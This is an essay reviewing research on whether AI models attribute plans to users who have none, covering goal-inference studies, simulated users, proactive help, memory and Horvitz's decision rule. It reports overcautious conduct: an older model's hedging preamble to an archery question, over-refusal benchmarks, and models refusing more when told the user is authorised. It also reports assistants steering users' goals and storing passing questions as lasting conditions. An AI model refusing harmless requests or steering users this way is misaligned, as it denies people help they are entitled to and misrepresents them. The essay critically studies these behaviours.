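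The instructions for this step call for "at least 3 insights", so the model has to find three even on a day when nothing much happened. This quota has much the same effect as leaving out the no-plan hypothesis. The model doesn't have to connect every observation to an insight, so an idle question might go unexplained. But the instructions also encourage it to ask "Why?" about strange behaviour, and they don't mention the answer that Anscombe allowed, "For no particular reason".

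Nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. The system's insights averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for statements from an earlier method that keeps closer to what people visibly do. For accuracy, the insights averaged 1.30 and the earlier method's statements 1.72, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So participants mostly agreed with the motives the system gave them. That is encouraging, but the sample was small, and reading a plausible account of your own motives may persuade you of it. Several participants said the insights included things they hadn't been aware of or hadn't managed to put into words. They may have discovered something real, but this also means that it didn't count against the system if they hadn't recognised a motive beforehand.

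Some of the errors were clear. The system inferred that one participant turned to social media and personal appointments when she felt pressure at work, and Zhao and colleagues think it read too much into unconscious behaviour. Another participant had been cooking with friends, which the system treated as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad for him, and he began to wonder whether he cooked too much. The researchers acknowledge a "tendency to overinterpret user behavior" and suggest letting the model abstain. That would remove the quota, but a model that declines to interpret an action still hasn't concluded that there is no goal behind it.

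A system can infer a motive without over-attributing. If it inferred that the man with the map was curious, it would be right. The risk comes when a system uses the motive to decide what to do next. The researchers built an agent, Dawn, that does this, and 12 other participants rated its proposals as meeting their underlying needs better than proposals from an agent that knew only the context of the task (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale). But Dawn first searched each person's day for open-ended projects that they couldn't easily complete alone, such as writing a literature review or planning how to finish a dissertation. The result supports looking for deeper motives in that kind of work, and has little bearing on idle questions, which the search was designed to leave out.

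*Do You Even Know What I Want?* counts invented goals directly. It gives language models planning puzzles in which a simulated person has told a robot only some of their goals, leaving out between one and five. The model sees the plan the person expects the robot to carry out and has to list everything the person wants. This is difficult partly because a plan can have results nobody was aiming at, like the marathon runner's worn-out sneakers.

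When the models answered immediately, 17% of the lists from one model, Gemma, and 11% of those from another, Qwen, included goals that the person didn't have. In a second experiment, the models first asked questions, and another language model answered on the person's behalf. The shares of lists with invented goals rose to 33% for Gemma and 36% for Qwen, although one would expect asking questions to reduce them.

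Asking questions sometimes helped. In puzzles about stacking blocks, the share of Gemma's lists that were completely correct rose from 13% to 42%, even though the share with invented goals also rose, from 19% to 38%. In puzzles about serving snacks to children, Qwen's completely correct lists fell from 24% to 13%, and the share with invented goals rose from 12% to 51%. These results show that a model can find more of a person's goals while also adding more that the person doesn't have. They don't show that questions to real people would have the same effect, because the model that played the person sometimes gave wrong or misleading answers, which may explain part of the increase in invented goals.

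Every puzzle had at least one hidden goal, so the models were right to look for one. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many goals they would have invented if the person had already said everything.

### Simulated users who always want something

Researchers often train and test assistants on simulated users, because conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect. If every simulated user has a goal, an assistant can misidentify the goal, but it is never trained or tested on a user who has none.

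Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train assistants to think beyond their next reply. For each possible reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation, and the training method rewards replies that tend to lead to good conversations. The reward for a whole conversation t, given the user's goal g, has two parts:

R*(t | g) ≈ R_ext(t, g) + R_int(t)

The first part compares the outcome with a reference solution for the goal. The second part subtracts a penalty for length and adds a language model's rating of qualities users value, such as how interactive the conversation was.

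The simulated user "operates with an implicit goal g", which it tries to reach over several turns. The tasks are writing documents and solving coding and mathematics problems, so an assistant does better by drawing out what the user wants. The training raised the interactivity score on the writing task from 0.46 to 0.92. In a study of 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. These are substantial benefits for people who are trying to write something, which the researchers had asked everyone in the study to do.

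The reward doesn't fit the man with the map nearly so well. Once he has his figure, no g remains, so the first part of the formula has nothing to measure. In the second part, the penalty for length would discourage an unnecessary list of border crossings, but the term for interactivity might reward a follow-up question about his travel dates. Wu and colleagues noticed that a model they had merely prompted to be proactive sometimes asked for unnecessary clarification. Their tests can detect such questions, but only as delays in reaching a goal that the user really has.

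Ma and colleagues also test GOOD on ten simulated shoppers. One is a marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake, and another chooses dinner by reading tarot cards. The shoppers are instructed not to reveal what they like too quickly, so an assistant that keeps asking will usually find a preference. All ten like casual conversation, but none is there only to chat.

A later study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), uses more realistic simulated users. It fine-tunes a model on what human users wrote in 301,396 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot use, and then trains an assistant in conversation with that model. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one in 58% of comparisons. An assistant trained with an ordinary language model playing the user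 did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons.

Some WildChat users were presumably just curious, so this method could in principle expose an assistant to users without plans. But the researchers also have a language model read each conversation and summarise the user's high-level goal. The simulated user pursues that goal, and the judges see it when they score the assistant.

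Writing down a goal for every conversation isn't necessarily a mistake. For the man with the map, a good summary would be "to find out how long the walk would take", which is the trivial plan to get an answer. But if the summary were "to prepare for a walk across Eurasia", the simulated user would start asking about visas and the judges would reward the assistant for helping with them, so over-attribution would count as success. Checking the summaries against the transcripts would catch the wildest ones, but it's often impossible to tell from a transcript whether someone had a further purpose, and the users are anonymous, so nobody can ask them.

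Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants on 283 real people, who each chose a writing task from a list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. The participants answered preparatory questions, for example about their audience, and then continued for at least five turns, whereas the man with the map would have left after one. Suh and colleagues mention τ-bench, a well-known test of assistants that use software tools, as another setting to explore, and describe its conversations as goal-oriented too.

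An assistant that learned what to expect from users like these would in effect assign zero prior probability to a user having no plan. It could do very well on all of these tests and still attribute plans to users who have none, because the tests include no such users.

### From the argument to the assistants people use

The calculation with Bayes' rule shows that if a system spreads all its probability over goals, it will always favour some goal, whether or not the user has one. It doesn't follow that the assistants people use every day work this way. A chatbot that receives the question about Lisbon may reply with a number of months without ever listing possible goals.

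An assistant could also over-attribute goals without inferring anything. If training has taught it to end every reply by offering to plan the next step, it will make that offer to both the walker and the man with the map. The offer would imply a goal, and giving the assistant a no-plan hypothesis to consider wouldn't stop it. So we can only find out whether deployed assistants over-attribute goals by studying their behaviour, not by arguing from their design.

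The measurements above come from planning puzzles, simulated users and small groups of volunteers, and none shows how often a deployed assistant attributes goals to its users that they lack. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for systems that consider only goals and plausible for assistants whose training included only users with goals, but it is still a prediction for the assistants most people use.

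The survey of users could test this if it also had someone who hadn't seen the survey answers read each reply and mark whether it assumed a further goal. If an assistant assumed one as often for people who said they wanted nothing beyond the reply as for people who had a plan, it wouldn't be detecting plans.

Researchers could also add simulated users who want only an answer and leave once they have it. Suh and colleagues' simulated users can already end a conversation, so the main changes would be giving some of them this goal and using a judge that lowers the assistant's score for assuming they want more. Researchers would still have to choose what share of simulated users to make like this, and an assistant trained on them would learn to expect the same share among real users.

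## What does it cost to attribute a goal the user does not have?

Premise 4 holds that an assistant serves its user badly when it acts on goals the user doesn't have. If the assistant adds a list of border crossings to its answer, the man with the map can skip it and lose only a few seconds. The premise would be true but hardly worth an objection if that were the worst outcome. But the assistant can also refuse to answer because of a plan it wrongly attributes to him, lead him into a plan he didn't want, or store the mistaken plan and bring it up again later.

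### Help nobody asked for

Chat assistants often end a reply by offering to do more. According to the news site Particle.news, OpenAI changed one of its models in March 2026 so that fewer replies would end with phrases such as "if you want". Users on Reddit had called these endings annoying, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. These complaints don't show how common the annoyance is.

Studies of proactive assistants, which offer help before the user asks, provide better evidence. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with help from an agent called PEARL, and four objected to its interruptions. One said PEARL interrupted him while he was putting an element on the track, and another said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it". The players rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked PEARL's explanations when they asked for them.

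Studies of programmers have found both costs and benefits. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 developers for five days. Only four of them (27%) rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, and seven (47%) felt comfortable accepting them. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes another study, with 24 developers, in which unrequested suggestions improved efficiency by 17% when they came at natural pauses, such as after a developer finished a function. When suggestions came too often, developers started waiting for them instead of attempting problems themselves.

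The players and programmers all had a goal, and the assistant generally had it right. These studies show that help can annoy people even when the attribution is correct, but they don't measure how much worse it is when the attribution is wrong. The man with the map might be more annoyed, since he has no use for the help. But PEARL interrupted people in the middle of something, whereas a chat assistant makes its offer after answering his question, so the offer could easily bother him less than PEARL bothered its players.

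*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reviews psychological research which found that people often welcome help they requested but can find unrequested help threatening. One explanation is that the offer implies they can't manage the task alone, but this doesn't fit the man very well because he isn't attempting a task. He is more likely to find a walking schedule tedious than insulting, although being offered a project could spoil some of the pleasure of an unplanned evening.

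Better timing wouldn't solve his problem either. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers who used a proactive assistant for a week felt its timing was good when the support matched what they intended to do at that moment. The man has no intention that a walking schedule would match, so there is no good moment to offer him one.

*ProAgent* (2025), the closest study to his case, tested an assistant that uses sensors to offer help during daily life. Several of its 20 participants appreciated suggestions about where or what to eat because they often struggled to decide. People who haven't chosen a dinner may have no plan for it yet, so unrequested help can be welcome without a plan, though they do still have a decision to make. The study also concludes that proactive systems should distinguish genuine interest from incidental cues, which is roughly the difference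 between wanting to walk across Eurasia and happening to look at a map of it.

### Innocent questions treated as harmful plans

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant, it included the previous model's response to a question about arrow trajectories in long-distance archery. The older model began with a long explanation of what it couldn't help with, offered to keep any simulation "framed for learning or fiction", and asked whether the question was for a game, a story, physics or real archery. It did eventually answer. OpenAI presented this response as a fault that the new model had corrected.

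The older model treated the question as a possible step in a plan to hit somebody or something. A curious user could have chosen "purely educational / generic" from its list of acceptable purposes, but he would still have had to explain himself before getting a straight answer. That requirement is hardest on people who have no purpose to give. Unlike a novelist, who can reply that she is writing a book, they can only say they are curious, and a person with bad intentions would probably say the same.

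Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal*. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) recounts how they began to measure it. With XSTest, Röttger and colleagues tested models on 250 handwritten safe prompts and found that overreaction to particular words was an important cause. OR-Bench later extended the approach to 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. Models now do much better on the early tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and found little room left for improvement on the classic over-refusal suites.

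Models can still refuse too often in settings that those suites don't cover. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models, of the kind an organisation can run on its own computers, refused more often when the prompt described a legal setting. It also reports a cybersecurity study in which telling a model that the user had authorization made it *more* likely to refuse.

A legal job or an authorization makes an innocent purpose more likely, so these results would be surprising if the models were refusing because they had inferred a harmful plan. The models may instead be reacting to words that often appear alongside crime. Similarly, a model that won't explain how to kill a frozen program hasn't inferred that the user is planning a murder. Only some over-refusals come from attributing the wrong plan to the user, so the published rates don't measure how often assistants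 attribute harmful plans to innocent people.

A defender of cautious assistants may reply that assistants should refuse some questions whatever the sender's purpose. Suppose 10,000 people ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and all but one are curious or doing legitimate research. Refusing everyone may still be right, because the remaining person could kill a great many people. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on questions about biology, includes a separate set of 15 prompts with no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic framing, and holds that a well-aligned model should refuse these at least 95% of the time.

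The reply is right about such questions, but an assistant can refuse them without attributing a goal the user doesn't have. If it won't give certain information to anyone, it needn't assume anything about the plans of the person asking. A curious person still loses the answer, but not because the assistant wrongly attributed a goal to him. The reply also doesn't justify the preamble about archery, since physics textbooks give the basic formula for a projectile's range.

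### Goals that the assistant suggests

Suppose the man reads the list of border crossings and starts to think he might enjoy walking part of the route. A week later, he asks about boots. The assistant was wrong to assume he had a plan, but he now has one because of its suggestion. Anyone who checked the later conversation would conclude that the assistant had understood him from the start.

This kind of influence isn't always bad. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people often left out objectives they later recognized as important, so a suggestion may remind someone of what they already care about. But an assistant could also shape people's goals without their noticing.

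*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) measures how much assistants contribute to the goals of shared work. Its system, CoTrace, uses language models to divide the goals of a conversation into small requirements that can be checked separately. It then traces who introduced each requirement and whether the other party prompted it. In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the assistants made 11–26% of the contributions that shaped goals. They rarely set the overall aim but contributed more to its details. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

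In simulations, assistants normally introduced 31% of the requirements, but this rose to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. The extra involvement didn't clearly help, since the number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

Users also failed to notice some of these contributions. Ten people planned a trip with an assistant and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. Nine said it had shown them things they had missed. One agreed with the outcome but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

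All of this evidence is about people who had a goal, because Kim and colleagues selected conversations that involved sustained collaboration. The finding that models rarely set the overall aim is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since someone who opens a conversation to write a program already has an aim. The result about vague directions suggests that an assistant will supply whatever the user leaves open. It would be a stretch to apply the 70% to the man with the map, though, because he has left everything about a journey open only in the sense that he isn't planning one, and he hasn't asked for help with one.

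*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) shows how an assistant could mistake silence for agreement. It examined 1,796 WildChat conversations for points where the assistant proposed how it would proceed, and found that users often carried on with the activity without explicitly agreeing. These proposals concerned the assistant's next steps, not the user's plans, but users could respond to a suggested goal in the same way. If the man asks a second question after the assistant offers to plan his walk, he may just be ignoring the offer.

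Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested what happens when an AI writes people's goals for them. They recruited 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions and asked them to write a reflection on the past year. Some participants, chosen at random, then wrote three goals of their own. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word. Human raters and a language model both judged the AI's goals to be better formed, for example more specific and easier to measure. But the people who received them felt less ownership of their goals, averaging 4.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.22 for those who wrote their own.

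Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% reported acting on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

These figures don't settle whether the influence of AI-written goals is a concern. They could suggest that people mostly ignore such goals, but almost half of the second group said they had acted on at least two. The AI based its goals on the participants' own reflections, so they might have done some of these things anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group without goals. The participants had also joined a study in which they would set goals, unlike someone who asks an AI an idle question.

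The experiment does suggest a drawback for people whose plans are still forming, such as the woman who asks about flats and winters in Porto. If an assistant turns her interest into a well-worded plan to move by September, she may care about it less than she would about one she had worked out herself. Chi and colleagues found that the loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low confidence in their general abilities than among those with high confidence. They suggest that people with low confidence are also the most likely to ask an AI for this kind of help.

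### Passing interests that stay in memory

If an assistant keeps no memory between conversations, a mistake about the user's goal affects only that conversation. Many assistants now store information about their users, so a mistaken goal can affect replies months later.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT had stored 96% of them without a detectable request from the user. When one person asked what Schopenhauer meant by a particular sentence, ChatGPT recorded that the user "is exploring" the concept "and its implications for knowledge". This may have been true if the person was a philosophy student, but if they asked out of idle curiosity, the entry attributed a continuing project to them that they did not have.

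A language model judged that 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased the user's messages or earlier memories, while 9% had weak support or none. But even an accurate memory doesn't show that the interest lasted, because someone can ask about Schopenhauer on Tuesday and lose interest by Friday. OpenAI's policy is to prefer durable information to short-lived facts, and Dash and colleagues found that desires and intentions were far more common in memory than passing emotions. An interest saved to memory may therefore look more permanent than it was.

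Such mistakes could be more serious with health questions. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 7,051 memories from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and again found that over 95% were stored without an explicit request. They report that ChatGPT recorded passing questions about physical discomfort as continuing conditions, such as a "persistent dry cough". They don't measure how often this happened, and symptoms made up only 4.3% of the health information in memory. Still, such an entry could be embarrassing if the user shares an account with relatives.

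The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on the blog mdcramer, complains that one question from two months earlier can keep returning "as some kind of a deep interest of mine". *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 1,700 questions based on long conversation histories. On questions unrelated to the user's recorded interests, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.94 out of 100 for avoiding unnecessary personal references. Adding any one of four memory systems lowered its score to between 38 and 78. The systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant, and the models gave those memories more than twice as much weight as the question itself.

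Newer models may do better than GPT-4o-mini, but *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) still calls over-personalization a central challenge. It gives the example of an assistant that answers a question about buying a car with a lecture about preparing for a presentation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people made about 1,000 comparisons between replies and didn't consistently prefer the personalized ones.

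OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer version of ChatGPT's memory, which works in the background to build a picture of the user and revise it over time. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This is useful if the trip was real. But if the system had wrongly recorded that the man was going to walk to Vladivostok, the same kind of update might later turn that into a record that he had walked there.

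### Missing a plan that was there

An assistant that avoids these mistakes by taking every question at face value will sometimes fail people who do have plans. The woman who really is walking from Lisbon to Vladivostok learns how many months the walk will take, but not that she will need a visa for Russia. A tenant who asks how long landlords usually take to return a deposit gets a general answer, although his right to claim the money expires on Friday.

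OpenAI gives a less dramatic example. A user asks what equipment they need for automatic flash with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT lists the kinds of parts that have to match and leaves the user to check whether they do. With the user's camera and housing in memory, it recommends a particular trigger. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, but the second answer would plausibly save a diver an afternoon.

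Mistaking the user's goal is most serious when the user may be in danger. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how 17 chatbots responded when users expressed suicidal thoughts and then declined suggestions to seek outside help. Eight stopped suggesting outside help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of the 2,550 conversations, the chatbot was still suggesting it after the tenth refusal.

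The user had stated the thought plainly, so these chatbots hadn't mistaken a serious message for an idle one. One reply that dropped the referral also kept asking about the user's safety, and the figures don't show which response helps people most. But they do show why an assistant can't treat every declined offer the same way. If the man with the map says he doesn't want a list of border crossings, the assistant should stop offering it, but the same rule could leave a suicidal person without a crisis line's number when they need it.

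### Comparing the two errors

Most individual mistakes of either kind are minor. The man skips a paragraph, or the novelist gets a figure for modern roads and has to ask again. The harms differ more in the worst cases, because someone can die if an assistant fails to mention a danger, but not if it makes an unnecessary offer. So premise 4 is a weak objection to an assistant that only adds a line about visas, and a much stronger one to an assistant that refuses an innocent question or stores a false medical history.

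Users can ignore an unwanted offer. An omission is harder to correct, but a person with a plan has a reason to come back. On Bratman's theory, the walker's plan poses problems about means, so sooner or later she has to work out how to cross the Russian border. She may then ask about visas even if the first answer didn't mention them. This safeguard fails when a user doesn't know that a rule exists or learns of it too late, as the tenant might.

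Users also notice a wrongly attributed goal more easily than a missed one. They see an unwanted offer or a refusal immediately and complain, but they can't complain about the omission of a visa rule they have never heard of. A company that relies on complaints will therefore hear more about unwanted help than about missing help, and may overcorrect toward offering too little.

But over-attribution can also go unnoticed, as it did with the people who missed an assistant's contributions to their travel plans. Sometimes the designers hide it. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on developing memory for Microsoft's Bing. The team first thought of letting users see and edit their profiles, but users objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team "had to hide it". Hiding the profiles presumably reduced the complaints, but it also kept users from correcting mistakes.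 OpenAI's newer system shows users a summary that they can edit, but the man with the map would have to open it to find out that ChatGPT had recorded him as planning a very long walk.

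## How can an assistant tell whether a request serves a plan?

An assistant could avoid most of these problems if it knew which requests serve a plan. The walker, the novelist and the man with the map all send the same words, so they must differ in what they want from the answer.

### Three tests for a planful request

We can test whether a request serves a plan by asking three questions about the user. Would she count even a correct answer as a failure if it didn't help with a further goal? Would she change or drop the request if she gave up that goal? Would she accept limits that the goal places on the answer?

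For the walker, the answer is yes each time. An estimate that assumes twelve hours of walking a day might be accurate, but she can't budget with it. If she cancelled the trip, she would no longer need the figure, or a rough one would do. If the assistant proposes to assume 25 kilometres a day with a weekly rest day, she can agree or correct it, because she knows how she means to walk. The novelist can do the same for her deserter, who has to travel at night and avoid towns.

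For the man with the map, the answer to each question is no. A correct figure can't turn out to be useless for his purposes, because he didn't intend to use it. He has no further project to give up. He may find 25 kilometres a day a sensible assumption, but nothing he is doing makes it better than 20 or 30.

The tests can give different results. The woman who asks about winters in Porto would stop asking if she lost interest in moving there, but she has decided so little that she can't give the assistant a budget or a date. A thin plan, such as passing the evening pleasantly, can satisfy the first two tests but sets hardly any limits on the answer. Asking about limits is therefore the most useful test for an assistant.

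All three tests concern what the user *would* do or accept, which an assistant can't observe. It has to rely on indirect evidence.

### What an assistant can observe

A deadline is probably the best clue in a request's wording that the user has a plan. Suppose one in five people with a plan mentions a date, but only one in a hundred without a plan does. In the Lisbon example, the invented probabilities gave a 0.46 chance that the user had some plan. A date would raise this to 0.94, but its absence would lower it only to 0.41. Many people with plans leave out the details, as the walker did when she typed her question on the bus.

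Quantities and named people are weaker clues that a request serves a plan, because people may invent such details for fun. Someone who asks how long the walk would take with two donkeys and a grand piano is probably imagining the trip rather than planning it.

Earlier messages help if they show the user making choices, such as comparing the prices of two tents. A shared topic isn't enough, since the man with the atlas stayed on one topic all evening. An attached file, such as the walker's spreadsheet of daily stages, can be strong evidence that the user has a plan, but a given request may not serve that plan. If the walker attached her accounts for help with a tax return and then asked who invented income tax, the answer wouldn't help her complete the return.

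The application also matters, because a question typed into a code editor is more likely to serve a plan than the same question typed into a general chat window, though programmers get curious as well. The user's behavior after an answer comes too late to improve that answer and is often ambiguous. For example, the walker may close the app after writing down her figure, and the man may close it because he is satisfied.

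### Lessons from search engines

Researchers have spent years using people's behaviour on search engines to infer what they want. Much of this work uses the information scientist Gary Marchionini's distinction between *look-up* and *exploratory* searches, described in *Unexplored Frontiers* (2023), a review of the field. Someone doing a look-up search wants a definite fact or document, while someone doing an exploratory search wants to learn about or investigate a topic and usually needs several queries.

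Athukorala, Głowacka and colleagues (2016), in *Is Exploratory Search Different?*, gave computer scientists six search tasks in a collection of research papers. People doing exploratory tasks typically began with shorter queries, such as "reinforcement learning", and scrolled further down the results. A classifier that used such behaviour separated two clearly exploratory tasks from two clear look-up tasks with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers added two borderline tasks, accuracy fell to 60.3%. They had labelled one of these, listing three common sampling methods, as look-up. Relabelling it as exploratory raised accuracy to 75.6%, so the drop was partly due to how the tasks were labelled.

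These categories would mislead an assistant looking for plans. One of the clearly exploratory tasks was to prepare a talk, which is a plan with a definite product. The man with the map wants a single figure, so his question is a look-up even though it is idle. *Searching the literature* (2022) finds little consensus on what "exploratory search" means, and notes that researchers often study it through literature reviews, which other fields treat as structured work with a clear goal. The participants were also following the researchers' instructions, so none of them was searching idly.

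Searches people chose to make themselves provide better evidence. In *Struggling or Exploring?* (2014), Hassan, White and colleagues studied about 3,000 long Bing sessions to distinguish people exploring a topic from people struggling to find something specific, since both issue many related queries. Always guessing the more common label would have been right 64% of the time. Their classifier reached 73.6% accuracy from the text of the first query, 80.4% after three queries and 81.7% with the whole session. An assistant might also learn most of what it can about a user within a few messages.

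But the study left out sessions with fewer than three different queries, which would exclude anyone who asks one idle question and leaves. Outside judges also assigned the labels, and Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have learned what mattered to the judges rather than what the searchers were doing.

A later study, *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For* (Yu and Limock, 2022), sorted searches with 69% accuracy into three established types: transactional, navigational (getting to a particular site) and informational. The goal of an informational search is to learn something, which again covers both the walker and the man with the map. Even a perfectly accurate classifier trained on these labels could not find requests without plans. To find those, researchers would need labels from the users themselves, such as answers to the survey proposed earlier.

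### Simply asking

An assistant can instead ask the user, but language models don't necessarily do this on their own. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, models that had to work out a person's hidden goals asked no questions until the researchers told them to.

People don't always want questions, either. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) showed 50 Americans real messages to chatbots with three possible replies: a direct answer, a routine question about the task or whether to continue, and a question meant to encourage further thought. The participants most often preferred the direct answer, though they more often said the thought-provoking question would make them curious. They were more open to follow-up questions when the message asked for advice or creative help than when it asked for an explanation. That makes sense, because people who ask for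 advice usually have something to decide. But the participants were judging other people's messages and might have felt differently about their own.

Borah and colleagues also tried to predict which of the thought-provoking questions people would find useful. Their judges agreed clearly on 57 questions and rated 39 of them not useful. Always predicting "not useful" was right 68.5% of the time, and the most accurate trained classifier was right 66.8% of the time. Accuracy understates how well the classifiers did, because they found some of the useful questions and always predicting "not useful" finds none. But with so few examples, the result shows only that prediction might be possible.

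An assistant that can ask only a few questions needs to choose them well. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) measure a question by its *value of information*, which is how much the answer can be expected to improve the assistant's best reply. On this measure, a question is worthless if the assistant would give the same reply whatever the user said.

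Researchers trained an assistant to ask valuable questions about pictures. They removed one to fifteen details from detailed descriptions of photographs and had a language model play a user who knew the full description. They rewarded the assistant for the share of missing details it recovered. When it could ask one question for each missing detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when the assistant could ask nothing, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

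The researchers then had 76 people try to reproduce photographs with an assistant's help, over 456 rounds. People could stop answering questions whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one, and the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the originals. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but its rounds were shorter, averaging 440 seconds instead of 534.

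This is good evidence that an assistant can learn which questions to ask, but much weaker evidence about whether to ask, because every request in training had at least one detail missing. The reward is a share of the missing details, so it would be undefined for a request with nothing missing. The participants also had a fixed target in front of them, and M R and colleagues say that people with uncertain or changing preferences need further study. The man with the map has a complete request and no hidden picture for the assistant to recover.

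Asking "What is this for?" may also prompt people to invent a purpose. "Nothing, really" can feel like an inadequate reply to a polite question, so the man might say he is thinking of a trip. If the assistant believed him, its question would have led it to assume a plan he doesn't have, which is the error it was trying to avoid. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

Asking about purpose may also spoil what the user is doing. *Asking for purpose disrupts action* borrows the philosopher Hasok Chang's distinction between an activity's *inherent aim* and its *external functions*. The inherent aim of striking a match is to light it. Its external functions might be to light a Bunsen burner, to learn how matches work or to enjoy the flame. The essay argues that people absorbed in an activity treat its aim as final, and return to what it was for only when they finish or something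 interrupts them. If that is right, asking about purpose before answering interrupts the user's curiosity, and asking afterwards would do less damage. The essay also allows that some activities deserve interruption, for instance when someone is doing the wrong thing.

An assistant that asks too many questions can fail to give the answer. In *AgentChangeBench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, GPT-4o scored only 11% on one set of retail tasks for telling customers what they needed to know, because it kept asking them to confirm things.

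### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the user is to have a plan and how serious each mistake would be. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, combines the two and illustrates the approach with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped people schedule meetings. For each message, it estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. Its classifier had learned from about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't, so LookOut, unlike many of the newer systems described earlier, explicitly allowed for a user who wanted nothing.

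LookOut then chose between making the appointment, asking the user about it and doing nothing. It was supposed to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. In the simplest case, with only acting and not acting, the program should act when the probability of the goal is above

p* = (N₀ − A₀) ÷ [(N₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − N₁)]

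Here A is the value of acting and N the value of not acting. The subscript 1 means that the user has the goal, and 0 means that she doesn't. The threshold rises as unwanted help does more harm, and falls as needed help does more good. In Horvitz's examples, it should rise when the user is concentrating hard on something else and fall when she is in a hurry.

We can apply the rule to the message about Lisbon by replacing "do nothing" with a plain answer. The values below are illustrative.

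| Response | User has a plan | User has no plan | Expected value if the chance of a plan is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the plan | 10 | −6 | 16p − 6 |
| Ask first | 8 | 3 | 5p + 3 |
| Answer plainly | 6 | 8 | 8 − 2p |

The plain answer has the highest expected value when p is below about 0.71. Asking is best between about 0.71 and 0.82, and acting on the plan is best above 0.82. When p is 0.46, the plain answer is worth about 7.1, asking 5.3 and acting 1.4, so the assistant should just say how long the walk would take.

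The value of information leads to the same conclusion. If the user's reply always revealed the truth, the expected value of the assistant's best response would rise from about 7.1 to 8.9, a gain of 1.8. But asking loses 2 points with a user who has a plan and 5 with one who doesn't, or about 3.6 on average, which is twice the gain.

Asking is best only within a narrow range, which a small change in the values can eliminate. If we subtract half a point from both values for asking, it is never the best option, and the assistant should switch straight from a plain answer to acting at about 0.78. A less burdensome question widens the range. If asking a user without a plan were worth 6 instead of 3, asking would be the best option from 0.5 to about 0.86, and acting would be best above that.

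The calculation also overstates the value of acting, because 0.46 is the chance that the user has *some* plan, which might be a walk or a novel. Suppose the two plans are equally likely and that helping with the wrong one is as bad as helping with a plan that doesn't exist. Then asking is better than acting even when the assistant is certain that the user has a plan. An assistant should therefore act only when confident about which plan it is serving.

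Asking is even less useful if some users invent a purpose. Suppose everyone with a plan names it when the assistant asks, but a third of people without one also name a purpose. Then someone who names a purpose has only a 0.72 chance of having had a plan. At that probability a plain answer is still better than acting, so the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said, and asking would be useless. A follow-up about limits, such as when the user wants to set off, might separate real plans from those invented out of politeness, but it would require a second question.

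Another difficulty is that a user may have a plan but not want help with it. Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paperclip introduced in 1997, drew on Lumiere, an earlier project in which Horvitz and others inferred software users' goals. It became notorious for appearing when someone typed "Dear" and remarking that they seemed to be writing a letter. Often they were, but they didn't want help. LookOut estimated whether the user wanted its service, which isn't the same as whether she had a plan. The values in the table are right only if a user with a plan wants help with it, so for people who like to do things themselves, p should be the chance that they have a plan and also want help. That would make the plain answer the best choice even more often.

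### When an idle conversation becomes a plan

A user can also form a plan partway through, though each user so far has either had one or not. The man with the atlas might get interested enough halfway through the evening to decide to walk part of the route.

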